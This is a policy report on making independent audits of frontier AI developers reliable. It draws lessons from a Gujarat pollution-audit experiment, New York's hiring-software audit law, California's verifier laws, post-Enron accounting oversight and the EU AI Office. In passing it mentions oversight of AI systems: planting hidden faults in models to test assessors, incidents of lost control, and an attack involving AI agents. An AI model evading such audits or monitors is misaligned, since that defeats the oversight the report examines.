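| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay, from the second year |

The engineers usually came about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew how likely a recheck was, but not which plants would get one. For the second year's pay, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the engineers' for each pollutant, and expressed it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. They then combined the gaps:

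*score = (average gap for water pollutants + average gap for air pollutants) ÷ 2*

A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the engineers' on average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

Under the new terms, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, and the share of such readings fell from about 29 per cent to about 5 per cent. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported particle readings in the narrow band just below the limit for 39 per cent of plants, while the engineers found 14 per cent in that band.

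In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors, which weakens the case for relying mainly on firms' good reputations to make AI audits reliable.

The new terms did not lead more plants to submit an audit. In a typical year, about 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted none, even though the Board could close them for it.

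### Which change mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they thought some would not work on their own. An auditor who earned more but faced no rechecks could take the money and still invent numbers. Rechecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business.

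The pollution that auditors reported under the new terms jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the pay made a difference, but nobody randomised that change, so something else might explain the jump. Auditors of plants under the old terms also became more accurate after engineers had recently rechecked one of those plants, which suggests that the risk of a recheck matters by itself.

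The higher fee probably made honest auditing affordable without making it especially profitable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new terms paid about 21,000 rupees more than the old ones.

### Why plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new terms was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. On one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old terms account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

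The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These plants also risked the harshest penalties. When the Board acted against a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for plants less than 1.5 times over the limit.

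The deterrence model from the report's first section explains the pattern. Suppose, using invented figures, that closure would cost a plant 100 and cleaning up would cost 30. A plant that an honest auditor reports as slightly over the limit faces an expected loss of at most 10, so it keeps polluting. One reported at more than ten times the limit faces an expected loss of at least 70, so it cleans up.

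The Board could punish plants in both groups, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them. The experiment therefore measures what accurate information adds when a regulator already punishes offenders. It did not test honest auditing without a regulator, which would be closer to the situation of American AI developers, and its results give little reason to expect that plants would have cut pollution under those conditions. Even with a regulator, the many plants that expected only a warning letter did not cut pollution in response to accurate reports.

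Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal problems such as collusion between auditors and the engineers who check them.

### New York City's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by race and sex each year, and must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

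The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

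*Null Compliance* (2024) examined compliance with the law a few months after it took effect. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, so compliance may differ in other kinds of work.

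These low numbers do not prove that anyone broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that the law does not cover its software. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other judgements. Two employers could use the same product and disagree about whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge either one. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a missing disclosure is lawful. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

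*Null Compliance* also found signs that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many products on the market, perhaps most, fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The two findings are hard to compare because the first counts ratios and the second counts products, and one low ratio among the 30 or so in a report is enough for a product to fail. But one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

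An employer with a bad audit has a financial reason to hide it. At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting all year would cost $547,500. If the employer sees a 5 per cent chance that the city will catch it, the expected fine is about $27,000:

*0.05 × 547,500 ≈ 27,400*

Publishing the audit could help applicants sue for discrimination. If that created even a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million, the expected cost of obeying would be $100,000, nearly four times the expected fine. The two probabilities and the $1 million are invented, but the law does require employers to publish evidence that could be used against them, and it gives them no protection when they do.

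Published audits remained scarce. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They note that even some auditors who have done these audits say they do not fully evaluate a hiring tool.

### How the city enforced its law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective".

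The department relied mainly on complaints, but complaints rarely reached it. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline went astray. In one case, staff told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, recount. (Their consultancy advises employers on these audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.)

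The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including possible problems with auditors' independence and methods. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or sought the help available from the city's technology office. It had taken the 32 names from work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so outsiders without legal power had done much of the searching. Because all 32 companies had published something, the review could not catch an employer that had hidden its audit.

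*Null Compliance* says the department cannot investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows it to look for breaches without a complaint. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) also notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. The city therefore seems to have had more power to investigate than it used.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

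Enforcement may now improve. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the city has given him more money, more staff and a data-analysis division. By November 2026 WilmerHale was advising companies to make an inventory of their hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such software affects employees.

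### Who should select, pay and recheck the auditor

Plants in Gujarat paid for false pollution readings, which remeasuring exposes. Employers in New York City may have received honest audits and published only the good ones, and checking the published reports cannot reveal the ones they withheld. An audit system therefore needs someone other than the company to know which audits are due and to receive every result, but New York has no central register of audits. California's SB 53 avoids some of the city's trouble over scope because it defines which developers it covers by their computing power and revenue, which a company cannot redefine as easily as the weight it gives to a score.

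| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work | Who can punish a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges | The Pollution Control Board |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | The city, poorly in the first two years | Nobody under this law, which punishes only a missing audit or notice |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody | Nobody |
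| Pooled fund for AI | The fund | The fund, mostly with developers' money | Not specified | Nobody, unless a law is added |

Gujarat's old rules required auditors to be qualified and regularly recertified, and limited each auditor's work with a plant to three years. But plants still hired and paid their auditors, and even with these safeguards, about three in ten readings were false passes. New laws on private AI verifiers include conflict-of-interest rules, which will have to overcome the same incentive to please the client.

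Refusing payment, as METR does, would not solve the whole problem either, because a developer that can choose among several unpaid evaluators can still favour the most lenient one, as a plant could with its auditors.

Concern for its reputation gives an auditor some reason to report accurately. Frontier AI has only a few capable evaluators, and Duflo and colleagues accept that audit firms in a concentrated market have more to lose from an inaccurate report. But they also note that in recent American experience, even highly concentrated audit markets did not keep reporting reliable without a regulator's oversight.

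### A pooled fund for AI assessments

Under the plan that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025, the common fund would choose and pay the assessors, so the developer would control neither their selection nor their pay. The plan cites Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees as well as auditing it.

Each developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels of the time, the plan put this at about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company:

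*0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million, and 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million*

That would be a substantial sum compared with METR's recent fundraising of $71 million. But under a levy on capital spending, developers that rent computing power could pay much less than those that build data centres, even if they trained equally dangerous models. A levy on total spending on computing would be fairer.

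An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them between companies after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding.

Gujarat's results support the central idea, but the experiment differed from this plan in three ways. The researchers raised the money for its central pool rather than collecting it from the plants. If a few developers supply most of an AI fund, they could jointly press it to choose lenient assessors, even though none of them could dismiss an assessor alone. The Board also ordered plants to accept the auditors assigned to them, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary fund or refuse its assessors access. The plan calls for sanctions against companies that retaliate, but expelling a company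 from the fund would only free it from assessment. Finally, the plan does not mention rechecks, which Duflo and colleagues considered essential for the other changes to work.

A law could close these gaps by making contributions compulsory, requiring developers to give the fund's assessors access, and reserving part of the money for a second team to repeat a random sample of assessments. Spending a fifth of the budget on these repeats would match Gujarat's rate of rechecks, though repeating an AI assessment would cost far more than repeating a pollution reading.

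Random assignment would also need adapting. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could all take the same measurements, but an expert in biological weapons cannot stand in for an expert in deceptive models. METR needed eleven weeks for one assessment of Anthropic, and a newcomer would have to spend much of that time learning the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. For AI, a fund could choose a qualified assessor for each subject, keep it at one developer for perhaps three years, and give that developer no say in its next assignment.

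### Why an AI assessment is harder to recheck

Gujarat's engineers could show that an auditor was wrong because both had measured the same substance by the same method, and the law set a limit in milligrams. Frontier AI has few such limits beyond those developers set for themselves, and Tech Policy Press acknowledges that standards for methods and for sufficient evidence still have to be written.

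Two honest teams can also get different results from the same model, because one writes better prompts, gives the model better tools or has more time. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, that does not show the first was dishonest or careless. A lenient assessor can choose an easy test or describe a worrying result mildly without inventing any numbers. Paying auditors for accuracy, as Gujarat did, requires a trusted second reading to compare with the first.

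Nor would a second reading have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was mainly about what OpenAI's own rule meant.

Some parts of an AI assessment are still easy to recheck. A second team can rerun a fixed set of questions on a saved copy of the model, or confirm that a safeguard was on when the developer said it was. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack similarly checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' messages.

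Assessors could also face tests with known answers. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A fund could have a government institute train a hidden fault into a model and give the model to several assessors without telling them what to look for. Those who missed it could lose future assignments, much as Gujarat's least accurate auditors lost pay. This would measure an assessor's skill and diligence at finding that kind of fault. Somebody with public authority would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable.

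## Laws that would give private verifiers legal standing

California began to regulate who may assess AI developers on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The state has not yet decided how much risk a developer may take.

A law can give a private verifier weak standing by recognizing its competence, or strong standing by granting it access to a company and giving its findings legal effect. California's two laws mostly provide weak standing.

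### What California enacted

Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency decides which auditors qualify as verifiers. It must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show their competence and list the tests and methods they would use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for example over false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity.

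A verifier must reach its conclusions free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay it at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This prohibits contracts that pay more for a favorable result, but industrial plants in Gujarat got lenient audits without such contracts.

AB 1405 is more specific. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include a check on whether OpenAI follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not METR's study of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

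Registered auditors may not assess controls they designed or operated, although the White House accord allows this. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An individual auditor may not seek a job with the company while working on the audit. Earlier versions also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that restriction, so auditors can now apply as soon as the audit ends.

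Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of the law's rules on independence and reporting, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. A large accounting firm and a nonprofit such as METR could therefore do the same audit under different supervisors.

The audit report goes to the company and must list any deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, and describe any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. Some evaluators have not been able to negotiate terms that allow this much candour, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. SB 813 requires verifiers to report to the agency and the Legislature each year, but only about their own methods, funding and governance, so a complete annual report could omit a grave fault that the verifier found at a developer.

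Neither law penalises a developer for failing an audit or for never commissioning one. AB 1405 penalises auditors who break its rules. The agency can refer them to the attorney general, and it can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire a verifier, and the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in a California Senate press release.

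Under one provision of SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording does not distinguish favourable audits from unfavourable ones. A developer could use a favourable audit as evidence of care, and a victim who obtained an unfavourable one could use it to argue that the developer knew of the danger. Lawyers for a cautious developer might therefore advise against having an audit.

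### The governor's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought forward the deadline for the verifier criteria to 1 May 2027 and the deadline for the auditor register to 1 December 2027. It did not bring forward the ban on unregistered auditors.

The order also asked the Government Operations Agency to study four stronger measures by 16 November:

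- requiring every large frontier developer to host verification organisations on site for periodic audits
- having verifiers check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would keep testing
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases of lost control

The first would make METR's currently voluntary work at Anthropic a legal requirement. The last would require reporting of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside SB 53's reporting rules.

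Four experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state published the resulting report on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state's announcement, lists "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" among the main recommendations. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to submit their models to independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

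The headline recommendations concern continuous oversight and do not mention on-site verifiers. But it is hard to see how an outsider could verify training as it happens without staff inside the company or direct access to its systems. The recommendations would also create a duty to undergo assessment and an official who can act on a bad result, both of which the September laws lack.

These remain proposals. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that Newsom planned to issue another order in the second week of December to help state agencies prepare. Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

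### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee them.

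The RAISE Act does not recognise or license verifiers. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a developer that uses them very little can comply by saying so.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognises a verifier | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, through a register | Nobody |
| Independence required | No control by the company, no fee tied to the result | Also no auditing one's own work, and limits on moving between jobs | None |
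| Must a developer use one? | No | No, but any covered auditor it hires must register | No |
| Who receives the findings | Not specified | The developer | The developer decides, apart from what it must disclose |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider the audit | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the act and $3 million for later ones |
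| Status in December 2026 | Signed, criteria due in May 2027 | Signed, register due in December 2027 | Signed, in force from January 2027 |

New York may still be better placed than California to act on verifiers' findings. Its financial regulator already sends examiners into banks, and its new AI office could receive those findings if legislators later made assessments compulsory.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has been before the US House of Representatives since July 2026. Rubio-Licht reported in September that OpenAI was backing it. It is still a bill, so it gives verifiers no legal standing. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

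### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding law in November in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

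Evaluators at Anthropic can only report that a training run looks dangerous. Amodei's law would add an official with the power to stop it.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually means that an industry has made a regulator serve its interests, but here Sacks is accusing a leading company of wanting rules that its rivals will struggle to meet.

The worry has some basis, because much of the cost of an audit is fixed and so weighs most heavily on small companies. If a year of embedded evaluation cost a developer $10 million, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.02 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Anthropic has also already admitted evaluators, so a legal duty to admit them would require less extra work from it than from a competitor starting from nothing.

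But the rules would restrict Anthropic too. A power to block training and a wait of two or three months between models would most restrict whichever company was furthest ahead. Legislators could exempt small developers, as SB 53 does for its main duties. Sacks's charge would be stronger if the companies could write the standards or pick lenient verifiers. The California law SB 813 deserves some of this suspicion because it requires the working groups that advise on its standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. It also requires them to include AI safety experts, but lets the agency decide the balance between the two groups.

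### The case for private verifiers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued for private verifiers in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under his proposal, a government body would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. The government would audit the private organisations and could revoke the licence of one that ignored its members' violations.

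Ball wanted an alternative to both a conventional regulator and leaving the matter to the courts. A legislature may take years to amend a technical rule, and by then the models the rule was meant for are obsolete. Courts act only after someone is harmed, and different juries can disagree about what a careful developer should have done. A private body could revise its standards within weeks and pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. Several such bodies could try different methods, and a mistake by one would not bind the whole industry.

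Hadfield, one of Newsom's four advisers, has long promoted a related idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, whereas Ball's proposal relies on a reward.

California's enacted laws provide neither. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in the spring of 2025, when it was much closer to Ball's scheme and offered "civil immunity" for harm from any model that a state-approved private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that legislators then replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. They later removed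 both the presumption and the private bodies' power to withdraw a model's certificate.

### The price of legal protection

One objection to the early bill is that if any approved certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer will look for the cheapest one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

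Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million. A strict verifier would cost $30 million, including the repairs it demands, and a lenient one $5 million. If both certificates give full protection, the strict verifier saves the developer $20 million and the lenient one saves it $45 million. The developer will choose the lenient verifier unless the government is likely to catch it. If *q* is the chance that the government revokes the lenient verifier's licence and the developer loses its protection, the two choices are equally attractive when

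*50 × (1 − q) − 5 = 50 − 30*

This gives *q* = 0.5. The government would have to catch lenient verifiers more than half the time, which would be hard for an agency that turned to private verifiers because it lacked expertise.

The enacted law has the opposite problem. If an audit that is only "relevant" in court reduced the expected cost of lawsuits by a tenth, it would be worth $5 million to the developer. That barely covers the cost of the lenient verifier and falls far short of the cost of the strict one. Legislators addressed the risk that developers would earn the protection too cheaply by making it weak, but this also removed most of the reason to hire a good verifier.

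Credit ratings offer some evidence on whether verifiers compete to be lenient. American regulators recognise certain private agencies to rate bonds, and the companies that issue the bonds usually pay for the ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Ball's hope that competition will produce better methods therefore depends on some mechanism to reward accuracy, which client fees do not provide.

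Requiring developers to hire verifiers would solve the shortage of customers, but developers could still shop for lenient verifiers. Someone other than the developer would therefore need to choose the verifier, or someone would need to inspect the verifier's work. The United States chose inspection for financial audits.

### What happened to financial audit after Enron

American law has required listed companies to have independent audits since the 1930s, but the accounting profession largely supervised itself until 2002. Its professional body wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean report on its controls within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001.

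Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board is a private nonprofit in form, but it has legal powers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their files and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year. The act also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

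Companies still pay their auditors, a conflict of interest that Congress left in place when it created an inspector to oversee the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes addressing the conflict itself through an independent body that would accredit AI assessors and help fund them.

Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States, so the Board has to inspect their auditors too, but some countries refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared the auditors the Board could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients manipulated their earnings less. The countries that refused may have differed in other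 ways, so this is weaker evidence than Gujarat's random assignment, but it supports the same conclusion.

China was one of the countries that refused to let the Board inspect their auditors. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares if the refusal continued, and two years later China let the inspectors in. They examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG's Chinese affiliate and PwC in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. The firms' registration with the Board had revealed none of these deficiencies. The Board had to read the audit files to find them, and it gained access only because Congress could ban trading in the companies' shares.

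Inspection has not made auditors reliable. In 2023 the Board found that 46 per cent of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, and the next year the rate fell to 39 per cent. The Board deliberately picks risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The inspectors were also open to capture. KPMG hired staff from the Board and used leaked information about which of its audits the Board would examine, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million over this and cheating on internal exams.

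| | US financial audit since 2002 | AI audit under California's two laws |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company have an audit? | Yes, if it is listed | No |
| What the auditor checks against | Detailed accounting rules | Standards that the state has still to identify |
| Who inspects the auditor's files | The Board, routinely | The agency, after a complaint |
| Who sees the auditor's opinion | The public | The company |
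| What happens to a bad auditor | Fines or a ban | Removal from the register and possible legal action |

California's reliance on complaints is the weakest part of its design. A developer that receives a lenient report has no reason to complain about it, and outsiders will not have read it. Only the auditor's own employees are left to complain, and AB 1405 protects them if they report misconduct to the state. New York City also relied on complaints about hiring software and received few.

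Financial audit also shows the risk of depending on a few qualified firms. Andersen's collapse left four large firms. In 2005, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters but settled for $456 million instead of indicting it, and many observers thought they did so partly for fear of losing another big firm. Far fewer organisations can audit a frontier developer than can audit a bank. If California recognised only two or three verifiers, it might hesitate to remove one, and the threat of removal would be a much weaker deterrent.

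Some already doubt that enough good auditors exist. According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, did not oppose the bill but thought AI auditing was still developing and costly.

### How much assurance an audit gives

An audit opinion is of little use to a judge or an official who cannot tell how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this by defining four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means that the auditor can be more confident in the conclusion, whether good or bad, not that the developer is safer, because the auditor had more access and relied less on the company's word.

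At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and take much of the company's information on trust. This is roughly the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier developers in general. At the second, auditors look across the organisation and use more internal records and interviews to check what they are told. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. The third requires deeper and more lasting access. The fourth is meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that distrust each other. Parts of the top two levels depend on methods that do not yet exist.

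The staffing figures for each level below are rough extrapolations from evaluators' recent work and from bank supervision. The last two are especially uncertain.

| Level | Access needed | Rough staff for one developer | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, selected documents and some interviews | 4 to 30 weeks of one person's work per audit | The Hugging Face investigation took just under 4, and METR's assessment of Anthropic about 27 |
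| 2 | Internal models, company-wide records and staff, for months at a time | 5 to 15 people, full time | Anthropic gave standing access to six METR staff, who cannot cover every subject |
| 3 | Direct access to logs and systems, without relying on staff to retrieve the evidence | 50 to 100 people | About 110 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 |
| 4 | Continuous monitoring that the developer cannot tamper with | More than 100 people, plus secure equipment | No close precedent |

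Second-level audits of the six companies that signed the White House accord would need 60 specialists, ten per company. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year in pay and support, the total would be $24 million a year, a small sum for the companies and within reach of a fund like the one proposed in Tech Policy Press. Third-level audits would need 300 to 600 people, close to the hundreds of public employees that Stein and colleagues thought a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need.

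California's own costs would be lower because its agency would supervise auditors rather than do the audits itself. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the register. That estimate covered enrolling auditors and handling reports of misconduct. Routine inspections like the accounting board's would cost more because inspectors would have to understand the audits well enough to find fault with them.

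The agency could use the levels when it writes its criteria for verifiers by May 2027. SB 813 already directs it to consider existing standards and frameworks. It could require a verifier to state the level of every audit and list the evidence behind it, so that a court would give a two-week review of company documents less weight than a six-month audit inside the company. It could also refuse to recognise any standard below the second level for the largest developers. Neither step would require developers to hire a verifier, but those that did could no longer present a brief review as a thorough audit.

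## The European AI Office, a regulator with power to compel and fine

The European AI Office already holds several of the powers that Newsom's advisers recommended for California. It is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it applies the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Developers have had to follow those rules since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and punish breaches only on 2 August 2026, so its enforcement record is just four months long.

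### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act places its strictest requirements on models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Commission can add models it considers equally capable or influential.

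Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the main duties. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using them. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act puts the duty to reduce risk in the law itself, so a developer cannot avoid it by promising less.

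These duties are general, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Developers outside the Code still have the same duties, and *Article 55* requires them to show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

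The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to test their models and to have qualified outside evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluator, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, but it has to report the results to the AI Office, which can question them.

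After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access, and may not sue them or close their accounts over good-faith testing. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but protects only evaluators the developer has accepted. Under the Code's reporting deadlines, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, compared with the 15 days SB 53 normally allows for a critical safety incident.

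### What the Commission can do

The Commission's first power is to demand information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can request the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The article mentions access through an API and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, adds access to the model's weights and the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect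 and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's employees have. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only for as long as Anthropic agrees.

The Commission can also specify how fast the access must be, so a developer could not obstruct a test with the query limits that hamper university researchers. It can make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do. A developer that could read those logs might work out what the evaluators were looking for.

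The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. The independence rule could be awkward to apply, because the people who know frontier models best often work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with the developers.

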